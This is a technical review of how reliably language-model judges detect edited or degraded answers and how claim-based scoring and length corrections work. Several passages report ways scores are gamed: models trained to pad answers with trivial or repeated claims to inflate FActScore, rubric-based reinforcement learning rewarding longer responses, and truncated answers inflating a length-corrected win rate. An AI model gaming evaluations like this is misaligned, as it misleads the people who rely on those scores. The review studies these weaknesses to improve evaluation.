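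To check the model's edits, two evaluators compared them with an expert's edits of the same answers, without knowing which were which. There was no clear preference in 82.5 percent of the 80 comparisons of damaged versions, so the model evidently damages answers about as well as a person does. But the evaluators had no instructions on whether to accept edits that left the core of the answer intact, so the check doesn't show whether every edit mattered.

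### What GPT-4-Turbo missed in 2024

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, had GPT-4-Turbo write answers and then damage them in 22 ways. In a stricter check, 17 graduate students reviewed the results and counted an edit as damage only if they would have taken points off for it. The collection has 1,884 damaged answers and 516 with harmless changes, mostly paraphrases and edits that the students thought deserved no penalty.

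Of the damaged answers, 528 belong to long writing tasks, such as advice on managing time. The edits to these answers introduced spelling or grammar mistakes, scrambled the order of events, made the tone or terminology inconsistent, or made the text vague, irrelevant or less coherent. Another 483 answers concern facts, and the edits to them changed numbers and names, negated a statement, added a false one or deleted an important one. The remaining answers test reasoning and instruction following.

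The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo missed the damage under different formats, and how often it reacted to a harmless edit (all figures in percent):

| Format | Long writing missed | Facts missed | Reaction to harmless edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 73 | 67 | 17 |
| Score with explanation | 57 | 54 | 29 |
| Score with explanation and rubric | 85 | 73 | 4 |
| Same, with a named aspect to judge | 86 | 76 | 3 |
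| Choice between two answers, with explanation | 77 | 46 | 26 |
| Same, with a named aspect and rules | 64 | 42 | 28 |
| Score against a reference answer | 26 | 11 | 37 |

Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude that simple scoring prompts detect more damage than prompts with a rubric. Most of that advantage disappears after subtracting how often the judge reacts to harmless edits. With the explanation prompt, GPT-4-Turbo reacted to 43 percent of the damaged long texts and 29 percent of the harmless edits, a gap of 14 points. With the rubric, it reacted to 15 and 4 percent, a gap of 11. The comparison is rough because the harmless edits come from all types of task, not just long texts. The rubric prompts also allowed only three scores, which hides small drops, as in the experiments on bunched scores, and a five-point scale helped slightly.

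Giving the judge a reference answer helped most, but that test was also easier to pass. The undamaged answer served as the reference, and any score below 10 for the damaged version counted as detecting the damage. In long writing, 41 percent of the damaged answers got a 9. GPT-4-Turbo also scored 37 percent of the harmless edits below 10. Llama-3-70B missed only 3 percent of the damage to long texts in this format, but it gave a perfect score to only 13 percent of the harmless edits.

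False alarms were also frequent in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), where the judges assessed an AI agent that works with patient records. Judges that saw only the agent's final answer flagged 56 percent of the correct runs and couldn't tell them from faulty runs with the same final answer. When the judges could see the agent's actions and the records, their score for telling correct runs from faulty ones rose from about 0, which means no ability, to 0.75. A judge needs something to check an answer against, which probably also explains part of the reference's benefit in the 2024 test.

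When GPT-4-Turbo compared a damaged long text with the original, it never preferred the damaged one in both orders, whatever the prompt. With the most detailed prompt, it chose the original in 189 of 528 cases, called the two equal in 208 and gave inconsistent verdicts in 130. Judges in LFQA-E, by contrast, almost never declared a tie, but they were comparing separately written answers, whereas the texts here were nearly identical word for word.

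### Missing facts are harder to notice than false ones

With the explanation prompt, GPT-4-Turbo missed 80 percent of the spelling edits, 57 percent of the grammar edits and 10 percent of the edits that broke coherence. Some of these misses are easy to excuse, since the students agreed that a misspelling deserves a penalty but not necessarily a whole point.

Overlooking a deleted fact is more serious, because the judge then can't tell a complete answer from one that lacks a key point. GPT-4-Turbo missed 64 percent of these deletions with the explanation prompt and 99 percent with the rubric. Even with the complete answer as a reference, it gave a perfect score to 52 percent of the answers that lacked the fact, but to none of those that stated the opposite of a fact.

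The prompt may cause much of this. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested judges on chains of reasoning with known errors. The judges found contradictions and invented statements more than 75 percent of the time under every prompt, but found omissions only 31 percent of the time under a generic one. A prompt that defined the types of error raised the figure for omissions to 79 percent without more false alarms. Telling the judge to look specifically for missing premises raised it to 90 percent, but the judge then also reported errors in 50 percent of the sound chains, up from 20 percent.

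A judge may also notice an error without lowering the score. Doddapaneni and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo read the judge's explanations for the 303 damaged long texts that had kept their score. It found a mention of a mistake in 36 of them, or 12 percent. Counting these as detected would lower the share of missed damage only from 57 to 51 percent. For deleted facts, it found no mention of a mistake in 44 explanations. GPT-3.5-Turbo looked for any reported mistake, so fewer than 36 explanations may have mentioned the inserted one.

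### Newer judges on similar edits

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested newer models on 200 pairs of research reports. In each pair, a language model had introduced one flaw into one passage and left the rest alone. Two annotators confirmed that the flaw was present in the edited version, absent from the original and not accompanied by other major problems (a kappa of 0.86). The judge scored each report separately and succeeded if the original got the higher score:

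| Judge | Original scored higher |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-codex | 47.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5% |

Equal scores count as failures, so a judge that tends to give the same few scores does badly on this test. Gemini 2.0 Flash probably gave most pairs identical scores. The higher rates may also partly reflect chance, because a judge whose scores varied at random and never tied would succeed half the time. A rate of 47.5 percent could therefore mean anything from solid detection with many ties to mostly noise. The share of pairs in which the damaged report scored higher would distinguish between these explanations.

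Judges did better in *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on edits to 250 conversations from MT-Bench. The paper's tool can remove the end of an answer, insert an unsupported claim or a contradiction, weaken required content, or add to the question a requirement that the answer doesn't meet. Two models took turns writing the edits, and a separate model checked them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lowered its score for 65 to 69 percent of the edits, GPT-5.6 Luna for 63 to 65 percent, and the small Gemma 3 4B for 47 to 53 percent.

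These rates probably overstate the judges' ability a little. Any decrease counted as detection, and the baseline was an average over repeated runs, so a slightly low score could count even if the judge had noticed nothing. The rates also don't show the large differences between edits. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed every violation of a required format but caught many of the unmet requirements.

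Detection also depended on which model made the edits, differing by 7.5 points on average across MT-Bench and a set of school mathematics problems. On the mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged unedited solutions with about 98 percent accuracy, but it changed its verdict on only 49 percent of the solutions edited by one model and 68 percent of those edited by the other. Some edits may have left a correct solution essentially correct, in which case Hassell and colleagues counted a sensible verdict as a miss.

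### Replacing whole sections of a paper

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LongEval*, made much larger changes. They had models write full-length research papers from outlines, then replaced between 10 and 90 percent of the sections in Qwen2.5-72B's papers with sections from other model-written texts. Their judge, also Qwen2.5-72B, gave these average scores out of 100:

| Sections replaced | Following the outline | Consistency | Redundancy |
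|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 84 | 72 |
| 10% | 85 | 82 | 74 |
| 30% | 75 | 65 | 71 |
| 50% | 69 | 57 | 79 |
| 90% | 52 | 50 | 70 |

The judge clearly responds to damage on this scale. But the drop at 10 percent is only three points, the same as the gap between papers by Qwen2.5-72B and by its smaller 7B version. A developer who saw only the average score couldn't tell whether a weaker model had written the papers or a tenth of their sections had come from somewhere else.

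This doesn't mean that the judge overlooked the replaced sections. It scored each section against its own part of the outline. If the intact sections still average 88 and the replaced ones average x, then for a share p of replaced sections

average score = 88 × (1 − p) + x × p

The estimated score for a misplaced section, x, is 48 when 90 percent of sections are misplaced and 50 when half are. The other levels give 45 to 51, except 10 percent, where rounding makes the estimate unreliable. A misplaced section therefore loses about 40 points, but misplacing one section in ten lowers the average by only about four. It's also odd that a section gets nearly half marks for following an outline it wasn't written for.

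Averaging section scores would hide a single false fact even more. If a judge took 10 points off one of ten sections because of a wrong number, the paper's average would fall by one point. The judge would also have to notice the error first. In *ReFACT* (2025), GPT-4o compared scientific texts with versions that contained an invented error and picked the correct one 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

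The redundancy score has no clear trend, which Wu and colleagues count in the judge's favor. This is reasonable, since a section from another text doesn't necessarily repeat anything. But the score might also stay level when repetition is added, which they could have tested by duplicating some of the sections. The paper is also inconsistent about what a high redundancy score means. It averages the score with the others as if a high score were good, but it describes one group of texts as highly redundant when most of them have high scores.

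### Rewrites that should reverse the verdict

Some judges only have to say whether a response meets a criterion, and a rewrite can then turn the correct verdict around. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick with such rewrites. FORTRESS and HarmBench contain responses to dangerous requests, which the judges mostly assess with a yes or no. The third collection contains student essays with scores from 1 to 6. The table shows how often the verdict matched the expected one, in percent, averaged over the four judges:

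| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite that reverses the correct verdict | 50.0 | 63.3 | – |
| Longer rewrite with the same content | 65.0 | 76.7 | 42.5 |
| Shorter rewrite with the same content | 72.5 | – | 47.5 |
| Unchanged response, scored repeatedly | 83.3 | 68.2 | 37.5 |

On FORTRESS, the judges did no better than chance with reversed responses, even though reversal is a large change. The edits may be at fault. GPT-4o-mini wrote them, Gemini 3 Pro checked them, and reviewers accepted them all without corrections. In a related test on records of AI agents, reviewers had to repair 14 of 16 edits meant to introduce violations, which Dev and colleagues attribute to the editing model's safety guardrails. After the repairs, three of the four judges caught 87.5 percent of the violations, and Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in that test, caught 68.75 percent.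 The task was different, but the result suggests that judges can recognize a violation when the edit has actually produced one.

The results for length are too noisy to be very useful. The researchers used only about ten responses per test, so one verdict can move a judge's result by ten points. On the essays, the judges matched the expected score more often for both longer and shorter rewrites than for unchanged essays, which only noise would explain. On FORTRESS, longer rewrites lowered the match rate by 18 points compared with repeated scoring, but on HarmBench they raised it by 8.5 points. The averages also don't show whether the longer versions got better or worse verdicts, so they aren't evidence of a length preference.

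Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, used many more pairs but a much weaker judge, Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 493 medical conversations, Mistral-7B wrote one response that should satisfy a given criterion and another that should violate it. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand. The judge then assessed each response separately:

| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
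| Verdict changed correctly | 186 | 37.7% |
| Verdict changed in the wrong direction | 88 | 17.8% |
| Both responses judged satisfactory | 107 | 21.7% |
| Both responses judged unsatisfactory | 112 | 22.7% |

The judge kept its verdict in 219 pairs, or 44.4 percent. (The paper's text says 39.6 percent, which is what one gets by adding the wrong-direction changes to the pairs judged satisfactory.)

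The judge accepted 59.4 percent of the satisfactory responses and rejected 60.4 percent of the unsatisfactory ones. If its errors on the two responses in a pair were independent, it would change its verdict correctly in 35.9 percent of pairs (0.594 × 0.604) and repeat its verdict in 48 percent. The actual results are close to those figures. Bagaria and colleagues call the unchanged verdicts "sticky", but the judge behaves as if it were right about 60 percent of the time on each response, with little connection between its two verdicts. To change its verdict correctly in 90 percent of pairs, it would have to be right about 95 percent of the time on each response.

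The researchers also kept the response and reversed the criterion. The verdict then changed as expected in only 16.8 percent of pairs with responses by Gemma and 32.2 percent with responses by Llama. For Gemma's responses, the judge marked the response as meeting neither version in 82.4 percent of pairs. That can be correct if the two versions aren't exact opposites. For example, a response that mentions no dose meets neither "gives the right dose" nor "gives a wrong dose".

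### Does a bigger edit make detection more likely?

The table lists some of these results roughly by how much of the answer changed:

| Change | Judge | Detected | What counted as detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | GPT-4-Turbo | 20% | Lower score |
| One fact deleted | GPT-4-Turbo | 36% | Lower score |
| One fact turned into its opposite | GPT-4-Turbo | 53% | Lower score |
| One passage of a report damaged | GPT-5.3-codex | 47.5% | Lower score |
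| Coherence broken | GPT-4-Turbo | 90% | Lower score |
| Response rewritten to reverse the verdict | Four judges | 50–63% | Expected verdict |
| Separate response that violates the criterion | Qwen2.5-7B | 37.7% | Both verdicts correct |

The last two rows don't have the highest rates, as they would if size were decisive, partly because the rates measure different things. A judge that guessed at random would score 50 percent in the second-to-last row but only 25 percent in the last one, where it has to be right twice. Where the rate counts how often the judge lowered its score, the rate expected from chance depends on how often its scores vary and tie. The judges, the kinds of text and the quality of the edits also differ. LongEval's results don't fit into the table because a fall in the average score from 88 to 85 doesn't show how many papers the judge scored lower.

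The rows for GPT-4-Turbo are comparable, and in them the kind of damage seems to matter at least as much as the amount. GPT-4-Turbo missed scrambled event order 75 percent of the time and wrong numbers 59 percent of the time, even though scrambling can move whole sentences.

Experiments that increase the damage step by step are better suited to the question. In the study by Gharsallah and colleagues, the scores of six open models fell as the number of false details rose, with correlations between −0.62 and −0.74, where −1 would mean that the score fell by the same amount at every step. KC's BabelJudge also has edits with adjustable severity, such as cutting off a chosen share of the sentences. But more errors don't always make a judge stricter. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), judges decided whether an answer was correct after reading the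 accompanying reasoning. False statements in the reasoning usually made them less likely to accept the answer, but adding more had no consistent further effect. The position of the false statements had a more consistent effect. In one test, Qwen3-8B accepted 61 percent of the answers when the false statements came at the beginning of the reasoning and 86 percent when the same statements came at the end.

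## Scoring key points and correcting for length

GPT-4-Turbo missed most of the deleted facts when it scored a whole answer at once. One possible fix is to check claims separately instead of giving an overall score. Another is to keep the judge's verdicts and use statistics to remove the effect of length.

### Counting claims

Claim-based scoring splits the reference answer into key points and the answer into claims, meaning statements that can be true or false on their own. A language model then decides which claims match which key points, and the rest is counting:

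recall = key points covered / key points in the reference

precision = claims that match a key point / claims in the answer

F1 combines the two as before. Suppose the reference has five key points, and an answer covers four of them with four claims. The table shows its scores and the effect of three edits:

| Version of the answer | Claims | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
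| With ten irrelevant claims | 14 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| With every claim repeated once | 8 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Without one of the key points | 3 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Recall alone gives the padded answer the same score as the original. F1 drops by more than half, but it would drop just as far if the ten extra claims were background that helped a beginner. F1 also falls much further for the padding than for the missing key point, as ROUGE did in the earlier example. Repetition lowers neither score, because every repeated claim still matches a key point.

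*MÖVE*'s judge dropped filler while it was listing the claims, so the splitting step can also hide padding before the counting starts.

Counting each key point only once makes repetition visible. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) describes a measure called nugget density, the number of key points covered divided by the number of sentences (key points are usually called "nuggets" in research on search engines). If every claim in the example takes one sentence, density falls from 1.00 to 0.50 when the answer repeats itself and to 0.29 when it gains ten irrelevant claims. The paper also describes a second measure, the share of sentences that contain a key point, which stays at 1.00 when the answer repeats itself. A writer can raise density without covering more key points by joining short sentences into long ones.

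Plain recall also treats all key points as equally important. AutoNuggetizer, a tool described in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025), has a language model label each point "vital" or "okay", where "okay" means good to have but not necessary. Useful background can then appear on the list and earn some credit.

*Judge Like Human Examiners* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives critical points a weight of 3, moderate points 2 and minor points 1. An answer earns a point's full weight for covering it and half for covering it partly, and the score is the total earned divided by the sum of the weights. If five key points have weights of 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, an answer that misses only a minor point scores 0.90, and one that misses only a critical point scores 0.70. Unweighted recall would be 0.80 in both cases.

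Their method also has a penalty score, which the researchers say covers irrelevant or contradictory statements. But the formula counts only contradictions of a key point, so irrelevant statements don't lower the score. The weighted score agreed with a ranking of answers better than a yes-or-no checklist did on all ten tasks, and better than a general five-level rubric did on nine. The abstract refers to human annotations, but GPT-4o produced the rankings for this comparison. The researchers also chose answers that were ranked far apart, so the test provides little evidence about closely ranked answers.

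### What MinosEval gained

Key points suit questions with a definite answer, such as "Who was the Taj Mahal built in honor of?", better than open ones. There are many good ways to comfort a friend under pressure, for example. *MinosEval* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses GPT-4o to sort questions into factual and open ones before any scoring.

For a factual question, a language model extracts the key points from the reference. A smaller model then estimates how likely it is that the answer implies each point and how likely it is that the answer contradicts it:

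score = average over all key points of (probability of implication − probability of contradiction)

This score measures how completely and accurately an answer covers the key points, and nothing else in the answer lowers it. For an open question, a language model writes five sample answers, ranging from excellent to bad, and then uses them as a guide to rank the real answers.

The researchers compared the resulting rankings with human ones on four datasets. GaokaoBench contains Chinese exam questions, AlignBench contains requests in Chinese from real situations, and the other two are in English. These are Spearman correlations, multiplied by 100:

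| Method | AlignBench | GaokaoBench | ANTIQUE | TREC-DL-NF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 16.7 | 5.8 | 25.5 | 37.6 |
| BERTScore | 18.1 | 16.4 | 33.1 | 50.2 |
| Separate scores from an LLM judge | 41.4 | 38.6 | 56.0 | 60.3 |
| Plain ranking by an LLM judge | 51.5 | 64.7 | 68.6 | 73.0 |
| MinosEval | 54.9 | 65.8 | 68.8 | 69.6 |
| MinosEval, questions sorted by people | 57.4 | 70.3 | 69.9 | 73.1 |

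MinosEval does far better than separate scores on all four datasets, but plain listwise ranking is almost as good. On TREC-DL-NF, listwise ranking is better unless people sort the questions. MinosEval beats it on all four datasets by a different measure, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking. The human rankings for the two Chinese datasets aren't fully independent of the judges, because GPT-4o took part in the annotation with three students. The students changed its proposed order in 98 percent of cases.

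These totals combine two very different methods. The paper gives separate results for AlignBench's factual questions and ANTIQUE's open ones. If the overall figures are plain averages over questions, the other two groups can be worked out from them:

| Questions | Plain ranking | MinosEval |
|---|---|---|
| AlignBench, factual (299) | 49.0 | 51.7 |
| AlignBench, open (384) | about 53 | about 62 |
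| ANTIQUE, factual (96) | about 69 | about 45 |
| ANTIQUE, open (404) | 68.5 | 75.9 |

Most of MinosEval's gain comes from the sample answers for open questions. Scoring by key points added less than three points on AlignBench and did much worse than plain ranking on ANTIQUE. ANTIQUE's references come from a public forum and may leave out points that good answers contain, which would hurt a method that checks only for points in the reference. ANTIQUE also has few factual questions, each with only two to four answers to rank.

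Other claim-based methods have had mixed results too. FActScore, which checks whether an answer's claims are true, reached only 36.1 on AlignBench's factual questions, and FineSurE did poorly on LFQA-E.

### True claims that say nothing

FActScore measures factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that a source such as Wikipedia supports. This differs from the precision in the worked example because it counts true claims even when they are irrelevant. Suppose one of an answer's four claims is false, so its factual precision is 3/4, or 0.75. Padding the answer with ten true but irrelevant claims raises its factual precision to 13/14, or 0.93, without correcting the false one.

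Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed how far this can go. They trained one version of Mistral-7B to write biographies full of obvious statements and another to repeat easy facts. Both scored well above the ordinary model:

| Biographies by Mistral-7B | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Obvious statements | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |

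Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, scored 82.2 percent after training on obvious statements. When the researchers falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies and then added enough trivial and repeated claims, the falsified versions scored higher than the originals.

CORE, their remedy, filters the claims before anyone checks them. It starts with a list of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as that the person exists. A small model estimates the probability p of each claim given those statements, and the claim's weight is

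weight = −ln(p)

A claim with a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01, while one with a probability of 0.05 gets a weight of 3.0. CORE then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another, which removes repetition. It also requires most of the selected claims to follow from the text they came from, because the splitting step sometimes distorts claims.

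With CORE, the trivial and repetitive biographies scored lower than the ordinary ones, and the falsified biographies never scored higher than the originals. The same pattern held for geography, culture and medicine. The experiment shows that the filter blocks these tricks, but not that the scores match people's opinions, because Jiang and colleagues didn't compare them with human ratings.

Filtering out padding also doesn't penalize it. If CORE removed all ten extra claims from the example, the score would return to 0.75, the same as for the unpadded answer. The filter can also let through claims that are surprising but irrelevant. In the stale-bread example, the sentence about rye growing well in cold climates is informative enough to pass. CORE has an optional setting that would remove it by giving irrelevant claims a weight of zero.

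Researchers still combine measures that don't penalize true but irrelevant claims. *Decompose, Estimate, Select* (2026), a paper on answering questions from retrieved documents, adopts protocols that include nuggets for coverage and FActScore for factual precision. An answer with ten such claims would lose no points for them on either measure.

### Longer answers and rubric points

A detailed rubric works like a list of key points, so a longer answer has more chances to earn credit. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion in HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, is worth between −10 and +10 points. The judge adds up the points for the criteria the response meets, divides by the total positive points available, and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. Irrelevant text therefore lowers the score only if a criterion with negative points applies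 to it.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of whether length raises such scores, in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. They asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 clinical questions. DeepSeek's median answer length rose from about 500 characters with the concise prompt to 1,900 with the detailed one, and Qwen's rose from about 800 to 2,500. Scores, which run from 0 to 1, rose by an average of 0.058 for every 1,000 extra characters.

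Some or all of that increase may be deserved, because a detailed answer can include more of what the physicians who wrote the rubric wanted. The automatic grader was at least dependable on single criteria, matching the majority of three physicians with a macro-F1 of 0.93 on 1,296 of them. Individual physicians reached 0.90 in a similar comparison.

Developers also train models to earn rubric points, which can reward longer answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), average responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer responses met more of the criteria that require certain content to be present, though this correlation doesn't show that length was the cause. Length had almost no relation to meeting criteria that require something to be absent. Rubric training doesn't always lengthen answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a model trained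 with rubrics wrote 364 tokens on average, down from 683 before training.

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, concludes that language-model judges rewarded complete answers, which tend to be longer, rather than length itself. Six judges graded answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams. Within a question, longer answers usually scored higher, with median rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna had almost equal average scores, 0.875 and 0.868, although Sonnet's answers averaged about 520 characters and Luna's about 230. Lin's conclusion is plausible, but Luna's answers may have been slightly better, and a small bonus for length could have hidden the difference.

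Lin's other experiment shows that the official answer matters more than the detailed criteria in the grading instructions. Removing the criteria but keeping the official answer left the judges' agreement practically unchanged (an intraclass correlation of 0.88 before and 0.89 after). Removing the official answer as well lowered the correlation to 0.63 and raised the scores by 7 percentage points. On the essay questions, the judges gave all six sets of answers nearly the same marks, whatever instructions they had. No people graded any of the answers, so it is unclear whether the essays were equally good or the judges missed the differences.

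A prompt can also address padding directly. The prompt in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) allows credit for extra content only if it is correct, relevant and not redundant. That should prevent a bonus for filler, but the prompt includes no instruction to deduct points for it.

### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval, a benchmark from 2023, became the best-known example of a statistical correction for length. A tested model and a baseline model answer the same 805 instructions, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. Developers could raise the win rate just by making their models wordier.

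To correct for this, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

probability of a win = 1 / (1 + e^−(M + L + Q))

M stands for the general difference between the two models, and Q adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. L is the effect of length:

L = φ × tanh(d / s)

Here d is the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is a weight that the regression learns for each model. Because tanh levels off, the thousandth extra word matters less than the tenth. After fitting the regression, the researchers set L to zero and average the predicted probabilities to estimate the win rate if both models had written answers of equal length.

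Suppose M + Q is −0.2 and φ is 0.8, and the tested model's answer is longer by one standard deviation. Then L is 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61, and the predicted probability that the tested model wins is 60 percent. Without L, the probability is 45 percent, so the model is no longer expected to win.

The correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. Dubois and colleagues asked models for concise, ordinary or detailed answers and compared the win rates, in percent:

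| Model | Version | Concise | Ordinary | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Original | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | Original | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

The length correction also brought the ranking of models closer to Chatbot Arena's ranking from human votes. The Spearman correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the evidence for a real improvement was only moderate (p = 0.07). One version of GPT-4 that gave short answers climbed 20 places. Since Arena's voters may also like long answers, agreement with them doesn't prove that the correction removed the entire length preference.

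Later papers found weaknesses in the length correction. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23 and 29 percent when only the requested length changed. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs both long and short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If a model always writes more than the baseline, the regression has to extrapolate to estimate how it would do at equal length.

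Truncating answers can also inflate the corrected win rate. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that did well and were about as long as the baseline's. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7 percent, but a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9 percent because the regression attributed the failures to length. Limiting the size of the length coefficient φ lowered it to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

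### Why a length correction can't find filler

The corrected win rate describes a model rather than any one of its answers. Once L is zero, the prediction depends only on which models are competing and which instruction they received. With the same weights, the formula would therefore return the same probability whether a model gave the plain or the padded answer about stale bread.

Predictions that include L have the same limitation, because L depends only on the number of characters. An answer with three extra sentences about rye gets the same adjustment as one with three equally long sentences on a key point.

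The effect of length on scores also includes the effect of whatever tends to come with it. For instance, the longer financial reports in *RubricAtlas* scored higher at least partly because they contained more of the required analyses. Subtracting points for length would also penalize that coverage.

Medical benchmarks now use corrections of this simpler kind, which subtract a fixed amount per character. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula for HealthBench Professional, a version of HealthBench for clinicians' questions:

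adjusted score = score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

where c is a constant. An answer below 2,000 characters gets a bonus. Zhao and colleagues applied a similar formula to ten models, with the 0.058 points per 1,000 characters from their experiment. The ranking stayed the same on cases built from real laboratory reports. On the standardized cases, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 0.453 to 0.407 and lost second place to Kimi-K3, which rose from 0.442 to 0.456. At that rate, Doubao's answers must have been about 800 characters over the reference length. The correction doesn't reveal whether those characters contained useful explanations or padding, and Zhao and colleagues present it only as a check on how sensitive the scores are to length.

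A fixed length penalty does give developers a reason to shorten their models' answers. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system whose developers responded to HealthBench Professional's penalty by instructing it to cut filler but never drug doses, warning signs or possible diagnoses. Its average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and its score improved. But answers under 2,000 characters, for which the formula adds a bonus, had the lowest average rubric score, 0.47, compared with 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000. The developers attribute the low score to dropped content.
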